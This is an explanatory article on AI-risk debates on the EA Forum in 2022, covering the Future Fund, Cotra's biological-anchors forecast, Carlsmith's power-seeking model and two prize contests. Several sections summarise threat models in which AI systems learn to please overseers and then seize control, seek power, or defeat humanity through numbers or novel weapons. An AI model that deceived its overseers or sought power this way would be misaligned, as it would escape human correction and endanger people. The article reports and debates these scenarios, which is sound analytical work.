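# AI discussion on the EA Forum in 2022: from the Future Fund's prizes to the FTX collapse

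## The EA Forum and its funders' views on AI in early 2022

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is the public discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with given resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity with roots in Oxford, runs the site and the EA Global conferences. CEA gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), long the movement's largest funder, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. Readers vote on posts, and a post's total score, called karma, affects how visible it is. Much of the writing on AI risk is cross-posted from two related sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

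In 2022 the EA Forum was one of the main places where people publicly debated whether advanced AI threatens humanity and how much charitable money should go to preventing that. Two contests that year offered prizes for criticism, one of the effective altruism movement as a whole and one of AI forecasts by a new funder, the Future Fund. The crypto exchange FTX, which was the fund's source of money, went bankrupt in November.

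### Why AI came first

Many people in the movement donate money for malaria nets and never think about AI. Those who rank AI first usually start from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. Longtermists argue that future people count as much as present ones, and that there could be vastly more of them. An event that killed everyone, or permanently ruined humanity's prospects, would therefore be far worse than the deaths of its immediate victims alone. Longtermists call the chance of such an event an existential risk.

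That argument favours work on existential risks in general. Prioritising AI also depends on estimates of how likely each risk is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief, which a person can state as the betting odds they consider fair. Someone who accepts the ethics but puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10,000 has no reason to rank it first.

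The FTX Future Fund gave similar reasons. It said AI might automate scientific discovery and push economic growth well above 10% a year. Humans might then lose control to systems with undesirable objectives, or a few people who controlled the technology might gain enormous power.

### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund at the end of February 2022. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) listed a team of four: Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy; Leopold Aschenbrenner; William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism; and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give as much as $1 billion.

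It began with an open call that ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69, about 4%. Some applicants had trouble with the paperwork. For example, someone writing for the University of California, Irvine, reported in a comment on the announcement that the university could not confirm the foundation's charitable status.

The fund also ran a regranting programme alongside the call, giving outsiders budgets to make grants from. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) offered part-time grantmakers between $250,000 and a few million dollars each, to spend within about six months. The fund had already invited 21 people, and by April there were more than 100 regrantors. They proposed grants, and the fund's staff checked each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours. The fund hoped that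 people with local knowledge would find projects its staff would miss. It kept the list of regrantors private. Some Forum members defended this as protection against flattery, while others thought it might invite nepotism.

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors made 168 of them ($31 million), 69 came through the open call ($27 million) and staff chose the other 25 ($73 million). AI received 76 grants worth $20 million, or 29% of the grants but 15% of the money. Effective altruism organisations ($34 million) and protection against pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) each received more money. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, and staff made one.

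That is a modest share for a fund with such strong views about AI. Few AI safety organisations could then absorb tens of millions of dollars, which may partly explain it.

Open Philanthropy had been funding AI work for years from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, which was worth around $14 billion. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to a policy centre at Georgetown University in 2019. Each grant was larger than everything the Future Fund had put into AI by June 2022. The Future Fund looked closer to Open Philanthropy in total giving. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) told Forum readers that giving $100 million a year would put the Future Fund at a similar level.

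### The sudden money

In May, MacAskill (2022) tried to ease worries about all this in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, which received 568 karma and 185 comments. He recalled CEA's first office, a poorly lit basement under an Oxford estate agent, where staff earned £15,000 a year and lunch was always baguettes and hummus. By 2022, Bankman-Fried alone had an estimated $24 billion and meant to give nearly all of it away. Assuming a 5% return, the movement would have to spend about $2 billion a year just to use up the earnings on its potential funds.

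MacAskill conceded that extravagance could repel morally serious people and that easy money could bias people towards beliefs that funders liked, but he worried more about thinking too small. He calculated, for example, that a $200 place at an introductory retreat pays for itself in expectation if it has better than a 1 in 500,000 chance of producing someone who later donates $100 million. He warned that potential funding could fall by a lot, "especially if FTX crashes", but expected it to grow. He was also on the Future Fund's team, so he was not a neutral observer.

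In a long comment under the post, one reader raised a different danger. They feared that with so much money available, nobody could tell any longer whether newcomers shared the movement's aims or wanted funding, and that people would learn to deceive grantmakers. They also described the community's wealth and reputation as borrowed from a few benefactors, who could take them back.

### Biological anchors

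For their views on when AI this powerful might arrive, both funders drew on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when it would become affordable to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation in a computer.

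The calculation starts with the human brain, which she took to perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Allowing for less efficient engineering, she assumed a transformative model would need ten times that. Existing neural networks then suggested how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, a model of that size would have: about 3 × 10¹⁴. Larger models need more training examples, and longer tasks make each example dearer. So

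training computation = F × H × K × Pᵅ

where F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that turn P into a number of examples (α is about 0.8). H is the "horizon", roughly how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer at once, whereas one that learns to run a research project might wait months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and she split it into three cases. She added three other biological yardsticks and weighted the lot by judgment.

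| Anchor | Yardstick | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
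| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The result is a probability distribution over R, the computation that training would have required with the methods of 2020. Turning R into a date takes three more forecasts: how much algorithms will improve (A), how many dollars someone will spend on one training run (S), and how many FLOP a dollar will buy (E). Training becomes affordable when A × S × E reaches R, so the probability of affordable TAI by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's A × S × E. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* explains that Cotra assumed S would double about every two years from 2025 to 2040 and later hit a ceiling at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

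Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote the summary for lay readers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gave the results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying the computation all animals perform per second by the time since neurons evolved. Most animals were tiny, so Cotra took the nematode worm as typical and assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds, which brings the total to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

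Natural selection produced human intelligence with that much brain activity and no foresight, so engineers with as much computation ought to be able to do it too. They could use smaller populations and clearer signals of success. Machine learning had also already matched some animal abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. She therefore gave only a 10% chance that TAI would need more computation than evolution did, and the anchor served as an upper bound. Karnofsky thought this anchor very conservative, but even on its own it implied about a 50% chance of TAI by 2100.

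The bound leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, and a computer that reran evolution would have to simulate enough of the world for the creatures to live in. Nuño Sempere argued in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* that storing text or running an Atari game takes little computation, but simulating an environment rich enough to evolve intelligence might take a lot. Ahuja and Schmidt later tried to estimate this amount in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* but made little progress. They instead took the energy of the sunlight reaching the Earth and converted it into FLOP at the efficiency of a brain or a body. This gave limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure. These limits are a useful check on the estimate for brain activity, but they don't settle how much computation the environment would need.

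In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the common complaints about the method, including that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by one giant run of trial and error. He valued the method because it made some positions hard to defend. He argued that if computation would be abundant by 2060, anyone who gave transformative AI less than a 25% chance by then needed to explain why, and he put the chance at 50% himself.

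The dates now look too late, for a reason few people stressed in early 2022. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She had based it mainly on one study of image classifiers, and she said openly that she had spent the least time on that part. She assumed that the effective supply of computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the real figure was nearer 10.7. Closing a gap of twelve powers of ten takes about 22 years at the first rate and under 12 at the second. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) had already moved her median forward from about 2050 to 2040.

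### The Carlsmith model

To judge whether powerful AI would be dangerous, and not just when it would arrive, the funders had a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The AI systems it considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over humans would help those plans.

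| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
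| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and in May 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10%. Changing the two 40% steps to 60% would be enough to exceed 10%, giving nearly 12%. His own low and high guesses for the steps gave a range of about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

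One objection to any such chain is that people hesitate to call a step nearly certain, so each added step lowers the product. Carlsmith tried a three-step version and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Catastrophe could also happen without every step occurring, so the product is a lower bound even for the kind of AI he was considering.

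Three posts that summer described how an AI takeover might happen. In "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover", Cotra argued that a model trained with human feedback on many kinds of task would learn to please its overseers, and could seize control once it no longer needed their approval. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed dozens of reasons to expect everyone to die, including that the first attempt to align a dangerously capable system has to succeed. Karnofsky argued in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" that AI could defeat people without being smarter than them, because huge numbers of roughly human-level copies could work together.

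In September the FTX Future Fund published Beckstead's account of where his forecasts came from. He found Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable", though he thought their total was perhaps somewhat low. His estimate of the computation required was close to Cotra's, ranging from the amount a brain uses to a few powers of ten less than evolution used. The two funders' agreement was weaker evidence than it might have looked, because they were largely reading the same reports. Beckstead had guided Carlsmith's investigation, and Cotra had commented on drafts. Carlsmith worried that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it.

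## The criticism contest and its entries on AI

On 1 June 2022, *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism. Lizka Vaintrob worked at CEA, which helped organise the contest, and the Future Fund's regranting programme provided the money. The organisers wanted anything from fact-checks to philosophy. They also asked for "red teaming", or deliberately looking for weaknesses in a plan or argument.

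### Rules and results

Winners would get $20,000 each, runners-up $5,000 and honourable mentions $1,000. The organisers offered another $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course. The deadline was 1 September, and entries could not predate 25 March, when the organisers had first mentioned the contest. Anyone could enter, anonymously if they liked. A person who drew attention to someone else's winning essay could earn 5% of its prize.

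The judges mainly asked how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. They also had a list of seven virtues to look for, such as being novel, focused and "constructive and action-relevant". At least two judges would vote on each entry, and no judge could veto a winner.

The results came out at the start of October. There were 341 entries, and the panel cast nearly 800 votes on them, so a typical entry got two or three. The judges disqualified about 45 entries, mostly for being too old, and awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 others. Nobody won the extra $100,000. The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two posts about calculations by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

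Only two of the 31 winning entries, Jennifer Lin's review of biological anchors and Haydn Belfield's essay on arms races, were mainly about AI. Another four were about existential risk in general, so they concerned AI indirectly. In one of these, Eli Lifland argued against the growing habit of presenting existential risk as urgent even for people who give future generations no moral weight. Going by the judges' summaries, none of the winners argued outright that AI gets too much attention. One entry was private, though, and only the judges and the organisation it criticised saw it.

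### Lin on biological anchors

Lin won $20,000 for a review she had written in April and later shared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022). Its two parts match the two ways Cotra's forecast could be right. Either something like existing neural networks would become transformative once they were big enough, or engineers could fall back on copying evolution.

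Lin doubted that the architectures of 2022 would scale that far. A theorem often cited as a reason for optimism shows that a large enough network of the simplest kind, where signals pass straight from input to output, can approximate practically any function, but not that training will find the right settings. Lin drew on theoretical work by Daniel Roberts and colleagues, which suggests that training such networks in practice produces something close to linear regression on a large set of features. Regression is a very limited kind of computation that doesn't use memory, for example. Lin gave the example of a network that has only seen sums of short numbers, which won't learn to add longer ones.

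A reader objected that the leading systems were not of this simple kind. Lin agreed that she had not shown the limit applied to them, and said she had wanted to illustrate how someone might prove such a limit. Another reader searched Cotra's report for the theorem and could not find it. So this part of the review gives a reason to be unsure about scaling, but it doesn't identify a limit for the leading systems.

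The second part is more damaging to Cotra's argument, because it attacks her use of the evolution anchor as an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt list three things that Lin thought a rerun of evolution would need besides the brains:

- an environment as complex as the Earth was
- a space of possible architectures to search, like the one evolution explored
- simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect the architectures to the environment

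Lin did not expect simulating the environment or the bodies to be a technical obstacle, though it could take a significant share of the computation. The main difficulty was defining the search space. If engineers define it too narrowly, they may leave out every design that works, but in too broad a space they may never find one, even with far more computation than evolution used. Natural selection started with a space that happened to contain human brains, and nobody knows how to specify another that contains a general intelligence and is small enough to search. Without such a space, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a safe upper bound.

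One commenter thought this was too much to ask. They wrote that engineers would evolve abstract digital creatures rather than copy brains and bodies literally, and would skip the long stretches when natural selection did nothing for intelligence. They also thought that anyone who could specify the right design would soon be running it, so waiting to see the design was like waiting to see an epidemic before preparing for one.

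The judges admired the review but had a similar reservation. They thought Lin had shown that Cotra's arguments did not compel anyone to accept her dates. But Lin had said much less about what people who had to make decisions in the meantime should believe instead, such as how likely it was that a small change to current architectures would be enough for transformative AI.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum reduced the disagreement to the probability that the brain has some "special sauce" that lies outside current algorithms and that a rerun of evolution would miss. The commenter said that Lin put this probability at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous. Lin accepted that description and replied that as long as this prior was a free parameter, it might dominate the debate about dates, because people who thought the missing ingredient was large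 would be "basically unmoved" by Cotra's calculation.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 80%. If the special sauce accounts for the 10% that Cotra's model gave to needing more computation than evolution used, and its existence would rule out transformative AI this century, then raising its probability from 10% to 50% cuts Karnofsky's figure to about 44%. Lowering it to 5% raises his figure only to about 84%. The sceptic's prior therefore leads to a much lower forecast than the priors of the two more confident people, whose forecasts are close together.

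Lin's doubts were all reasons to expect later dates. Ahuja and Schmidt reported that she thought waiting for a new paradigm might add well over 30 years. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late. Lin was right that the upper bound was flawed, but engineers never had to rerun evolution.

### The cost of an environment

In August, Nuño Sempere, who won $5,000 for a critique of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, had pressed the point about the computation needed to simulate the environment. Cotra had pointed out that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves. She expected the computation used by agents to keep up with that used by their environments, but Sempere was not persuaded.

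A commenter tried to settle the matter with a calculation. Cotra's animals together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so a simulator could use another 4 × 10²⁴ on their surroundings and barely change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that provides about one high-end graphics card per ten-metre square, which the commenter thought was probably enough for detailed physics. But most of Cotra's 10²¹ creatures are tiny worms, and if every worm needed its own detailed surroundings, the computation needed would rise by a factor of about ten million.

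Sempere doubted that the squares could run separately, since things move from one to the next. Another participant added that simulating environments might not get cheaper as fast as machine learning does. The estimates vary enormously. In the list that Ahuja and Schmidt compiled, Sempere's own rough figures run from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to at least 4 × 10²⁹, far below 10⁴¹. A different critic, who wanted to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule, put the requirement at 10⁶⁰.

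How much this matters depends on how people use the evolution anchor. The commenter with the graphics cards used it only as a loose bound, and said that moving it by a factor of a million would hardly affect their forecast. Sempere was thinking of people who were otherwise sceptical about AI but found the anchor persuasive by itself. For them, Karnofsky's point that this anchor alone implied an even chance of transformative AI by 2100 would be much weaker.

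### Races, pessimism and takeover

Belfield's essay, "Are you really in a race?", won $5,000. It is about two clever and well-meaning men who were sure they were racing a dangerous enemy. The physicist Leo Szilárd pushed for an American atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first, but by 1942 the Germans had given up on a full-scale bomb programme. Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy when American planners feared a huge Soviet lead in missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States.

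Belfield feared that people working on AI safety and governance would one day convince themselves of something similar and speed up the technology they were worried about. The two cases show that good intentions and inside knowledge are poor protection against imagining a race, though they can't show how often people do so, and some races are real. The judges found the story compelling but its advice vague, and one called the subject "the most important current question in the world".

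David Thorstad, a philosopher, received $1,000 for an argument that pessimism about existential risk undermines the case for reducing it. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the chance of catastrophe is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

V = v × (1 − r) / r

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever r is. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, which is a lot, but far less than the astronomical values longtermists talk about. Cutting the risk by the same fraction is worth no more if r is 20% than if it is 1%, because at 20% another catastrophe would probably come soon anyway.

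The way out is to believe in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will later fall to almost nothing and stay there. If risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if risk stays constant. So a longtermist who is alarmed about AI must also be very optimistic about what comes after the danger has passed.

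The judges complained that Thorstad had not discussed the reasons for believing in such a decline. They thought the top comment under the post had done this so well that they gave it $1,000 too, from the Forum's own budget, although nobody had entered it. The comment and the essay are compatible, because Thorstad had shown which assumption the argument depends on and the comment discussed whether to accept it.

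James Fodor's entry, which won no prize, came closest to challenging the danger itself. He examined the three takeover stories by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky and called much of the discussion "highly superficial". He thought they assumed that enough intelligence would produce rapid scientific progress. He objected that the number of academic papers published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without any obvious acceleration of science. He also argued that an AI could master Go in a day by playing against itself but couldn't do research that way.

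Fodor also argued that new weapons take years to develop. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from its first design to large-scale production, and a new aircraft carrier took about ten. To build a secret nanofactory or engineer a plague, an AI would need equipment, materials, long rounds of testing and people to help it. Fodor noted that Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers largely through personal presence, and he asked how a program would learn to do that through text or video.

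The best reply in the thread went through the essay point by point. The commenter argued that video game speedrunners finish far faster than ordinary good players because they know exactly what to do, and that a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments for the same reason. Only one of many possible technologies would have to work. On social skills, the commenter said that future systems would have read the whole internet and chatted with millions of people. The commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that Fodor might say three to ten years.

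Those ranges overlap, so the two were closer than they sounded. They disagreed about how far thinking can replace experiments, and neither had much evidence about that. Fodor's examples are all human projects, and the video game has fixed, known rules. Karnofsky's version also depends less than Yudkowsky's on exotic weapons, because its AIs win by outnumbering people and can gain time on property that people don't control.

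### Whether the contest favoured friendly critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in an entry that the contest was set up to produce mild criticism. He listed 21 assumptions that he believed the organisers took for granted, including utilitarianism, quantification and the view that people should plan their lives around their impact, and he strongly disagreed with 13 of them. He then went through the rules almost word by word. He pointed out that most of the passage asking for "critical" work explained that an entry need not disagree with anything, and argued that the request for constructive suggestions would put off anyone who had found a serious problem but had no solution. He also noted that the judges all came from inside the movement.

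His list also included concern about existential risk, but he called it "super important". He did not attack the priority of AI, even in this hostile reading of the contest.

Mowshowitz won $1,000 for his criticism of the contest. Many judges rejected his claims about criticism, but the organisers admitted that every judge had a conflict of interest in assessing them. The prize does not refute his claims either. It may well have been an example of what Michael Nielsen, a scientist who won $5,000 for his notes on effective altruism, called "EA judo". A critic points out something wrong with the movement, and its members answer that fixing the fault would be a more effective way of doing good, so the criticism only strengthens the case for effective altruism.

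One judge, who read 170 of the entries, complained that most critics made the same points, some of which went back to 2011, and that almost all the academic papers addressed the movement as it was before its turn to longtermism. The judge thought the fairest criticism from outsiders was that choosing between causes depends on fiddly philosophical questions, and that people in the movement rarely act as if they knew this. The judge made an exception for AI, which they thought was by then bound to have some major effect, existential or not. They also suspected that fundamental criticism takes about three years to change anyone's mind. If so, a contest whose judges decide in September what has changed their minds will tend to miss it.

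Jacobs (2025), in *How democratic is effective altruism really*, granted that prizes for criticism looked like strong evidence of openness, but thought that comparing winners with losers complicated the picture. In the Forum discussion of Jacobs's essay, a reader counted only four of the 31 winning entries as criticism of effective altruism in the ordinary sense, meaning something a sceptical outsider might say or that might make a member think of leaving. This strict count excludes the entries by Lukas Gloor, who won $20,000 for rejecting the usual way of asking which populations are better, and Spencer Greenberg, who argued that many members' moral beliefs contradict each other.

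The charge is partly right. The rules openly favoured practical suggestions, and one judge guessed that the more an entry attacked the movement's foundations, the fewer clear recommendations it made. The two winners largely shared the worry about dangerous AI, while Fodor's entry, which questioned the takeover stories, won nothing. But his piece was short, and he said he had lacked the time for a fuller one. A left-leaning judge who doubted the takeover stories named it as a favourite. That judge had expected little from the contest and was pleasantly surprised by the result, though they still wanted well-informed criticism from socialists and anarchists. They liked Nielsen's idea of a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism, to see whether it would choose the same winners.

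### Warnings about Bankman-Fried

In another entry that won nothing, an author writing as Sven Rone argued that the movement's reliance on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried gave it an incentive to adopt views that suited them, and that it had failed to recognise or publicise this conflict of interest. Rone's main example was 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, which had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably. Rone advised readers to be sceptical wherever the movement's interests, including money, prestige and friendship, were at stake.

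The panel itself had a conflict of interest, since Bankman-Fried's fund paid for the prizes. One judge still recommended the essay publicly after the results. The judge did not agree with all of it, but thought the risk of depending on a few funders was important, and noted that nobody seemed to have posted it on the Forum.

Rone was mainly concerned with how the money affected its recipients. A commenter under the contest results wished that someone had entered a critique of the movement's lack of interest in the ethics of Bankman-Fried's wealth. They asked whether any of it had come from fees on the scams, Ponzi schemes and money laundering in crypto markets. They said that FTX had links to companies they considered shady, and seemed to be buying more of them. The commenter promised to retract the question and apologise if there was a good explanation, but thought that more people ought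 to know that explanation.

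## The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022, about a week before the results of the criticism contest, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that their interest in AI rested on difficult judgment calls that outsiders had not examined enough. They thought AI might be a "misguided sideshow", or might deserve even more attention, and they wanted to know which before they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

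### Terms

The fund published its probabilities for three propositions, with thresholds that an entry had to reach to win a large prize.

| Proposition | Fund's position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI is developed by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or drastically curtail its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
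| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund asked readers to imagine AI systems that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as any AI that would transform the world as profoundly as those systems would.

An entry that moved one of the fund's probabilities to a threshold set for it would earn $500,000, and one that moved either the 15% or the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position, even if its probabilities did not change. If nobody won any of these prizes, it would pay $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of at least three others, for a total of at least $195,000. Entries had to be new work and were due by 23 December.

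The fund was judging challenges to its own beliefs, and it admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge a mistake. It therefore planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The company Good Judgment would choose them. If this panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the entrant could get $200,000 or more.

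The probabilities were Beckstead's own betting odds. His 15% drew on the Carlsmith model. For the dates, he started with work by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who had estimated when AGI might arrive from little more than how long people had been trying to build it. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036. Beckstead thought hardware and algorithms would probably keep improving for some decades and then slow down, so he gave the early years about twice as much weight as the end of the century.

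His figures are consistent with a yearly probability of AGI that starts at about 1% and declines steadily to half that by 2100, which adds up to 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The same curve gives only about 7% by 2030. Beckstead was impressed enough by deep learning that he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but he had seen no argument for such early dates that persuaded him to depart far from these models.

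### Objections to the rules

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail, and they suggested many reasons. Guy Raveh found it odd to spend so much on changing one person's views when the fund could reward arguments that persuaded many people. The fund had already addressed this in its announcement, saying it would learn most by testing the probabilities it acted on.

That makes sense for a funder, but it made it hard for entrants to know which doubts to address. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had begun writing a case for a higher risk but couldn't tell whether it addressed Beckstead's main doubts, since Beckstead had probably read the same arguments. Beckstead replied that it would help to explain how Carlsmith's probabilities should differ, or to propose another set of steps.

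The blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect to succeed where paid experts had failed. Open Philanthropy had commissioned academics to review Davidson's reports on the date of AGI and on explosive economic growth. By nostalgebraist's count, all three reviews of the AGI report were strongly negative, and so were two of the three by economists who had read the final version of the growth report. One of these economists, Dietrich Vollrath, put the probability of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". Karnofsky was more confident after the review process than before it.

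Davidson answered that he had published a response to every review. He also pointed out that two of the three reviews of the first report objected to its precision and didn't call its estimate too high, but he agreed that the two economists thought explosive growth far less likely than he did. Both sides had explained their reasons, and nobody had changed their mind. An expert outside the movement could reasonably have read this exchange and decided not to enter the contest.

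Michael Dickens pointed out that an argument could greatly change the fund's spending without changing any of the three numbers. Cutting the risk from 15% to 1.5% makes AI safety work a tenth as cost-effective, and so does learning that the problem will cost ten times as much to solve. Dickens thought it would be much easier to change someone's mind about the cost than about the risk. The rules also did not cover arguments that some other danger deserved the money more. Beckstead said the fund had wanted to start with something it could judge relatively cleanly.

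Nuño Sempere objected to the prize's thresholds. Two entries might each move Beckstead halfway to a threshold, and the prize might then depend on which he read first. Someone with evidence on both sides would do best to withhold the evidence for one side. Sempere proposed paying in proportion to how far an entry changed Beckstead's view. The fund could pay for smaller changes, but only at its discretion.

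Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Forum member, replied that an update a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth about a hundredth as much as one that reaches it. For example, a funder might divide its money between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI, in proportion to their probabilities. If it moves from 50% to 51% on early AGI, it reallocates 1% of its budget, and that money does about 1% more good. An update ten times as large reallocates ten times as much money, and the gain per reallocated dollar is also ten times as large, so the value of an update grows roughly with its square. Sempere accepted that large updates might be worth much more, but he still thought that the fund should reward information rather than persuasion, because a prize for persuasion encourages one-sided essays.

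### Bates and the 1.6% risk

Alex Bates, the health economist who had just won the criticism contest's largest award, tried to win the biggest prize. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* adapted the six steps of the Carlsmith model to the fund's question and asked 42 people interested in AI risk to give a probability for each. A computer then picked one answer to each question at random, multiplied the six together and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, but about one in 20 was 50% or more. Bates's headline average was 1.6%, which would have been worth $1.5 million if Beckstead had adopted it.

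The results are so low because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise it. Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why nobody has seen aliens. The average number of civilisations can be huge if there is some chance of billions, even though humanity is quite likely alone.

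The analogy has an important flaw. An average number of civilisations is not the probability that any exist, but when someone is unsure which of several levels of risk they face, their overall risk is the average of those levels, weighted by how likely each one is.

The conclusion depended heavily on how Bates averaged the 5,000 results. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying all n of them, taking the nth root and converting back to a probability. The ordinary arithmetic mean of the same results is 9.65%, which is below Beckstead's 15% but not low enough to reach the 7% threshold.

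A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation, but not on the prize, explained the problem with two coins. One is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and both are equally likely. The chance of getting two heads is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the arithmetic mean is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds is

√(1/99 × 49/51) ≈ 0.0985

which is a probability of about 9%. (The reader gave 9.85%, which is the odds and not the probability.) Now suppose someone offers a bet that wins $80 on two heads and loses $20 otherwise. At 25% the bet gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking. Anyone who used the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 and turn it down.

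The geometric mean of odds is useful for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, later defended it, saying it had the best record at this. He thought Bates's main mistake was to treat the six answers as independent, and that Bates should have worked out each person's total risk before combining the totals.

Bates also multiplied the average answers to the six questions and got 18.7%. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from his method of averaging, though he presented it as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously. The six averages were also geometric means of odds, which are higher than arithmetic means when most answers are high. For answers of 50% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 74.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 91%. With arithmetic means at every step, the product is 9.74%, almost the same as the arithmetic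 mean of the simulations, as expected with independent draws. Bates's choice of average therefore raised the estimates for the individual steps but lowered the final estimate for catastrophe.

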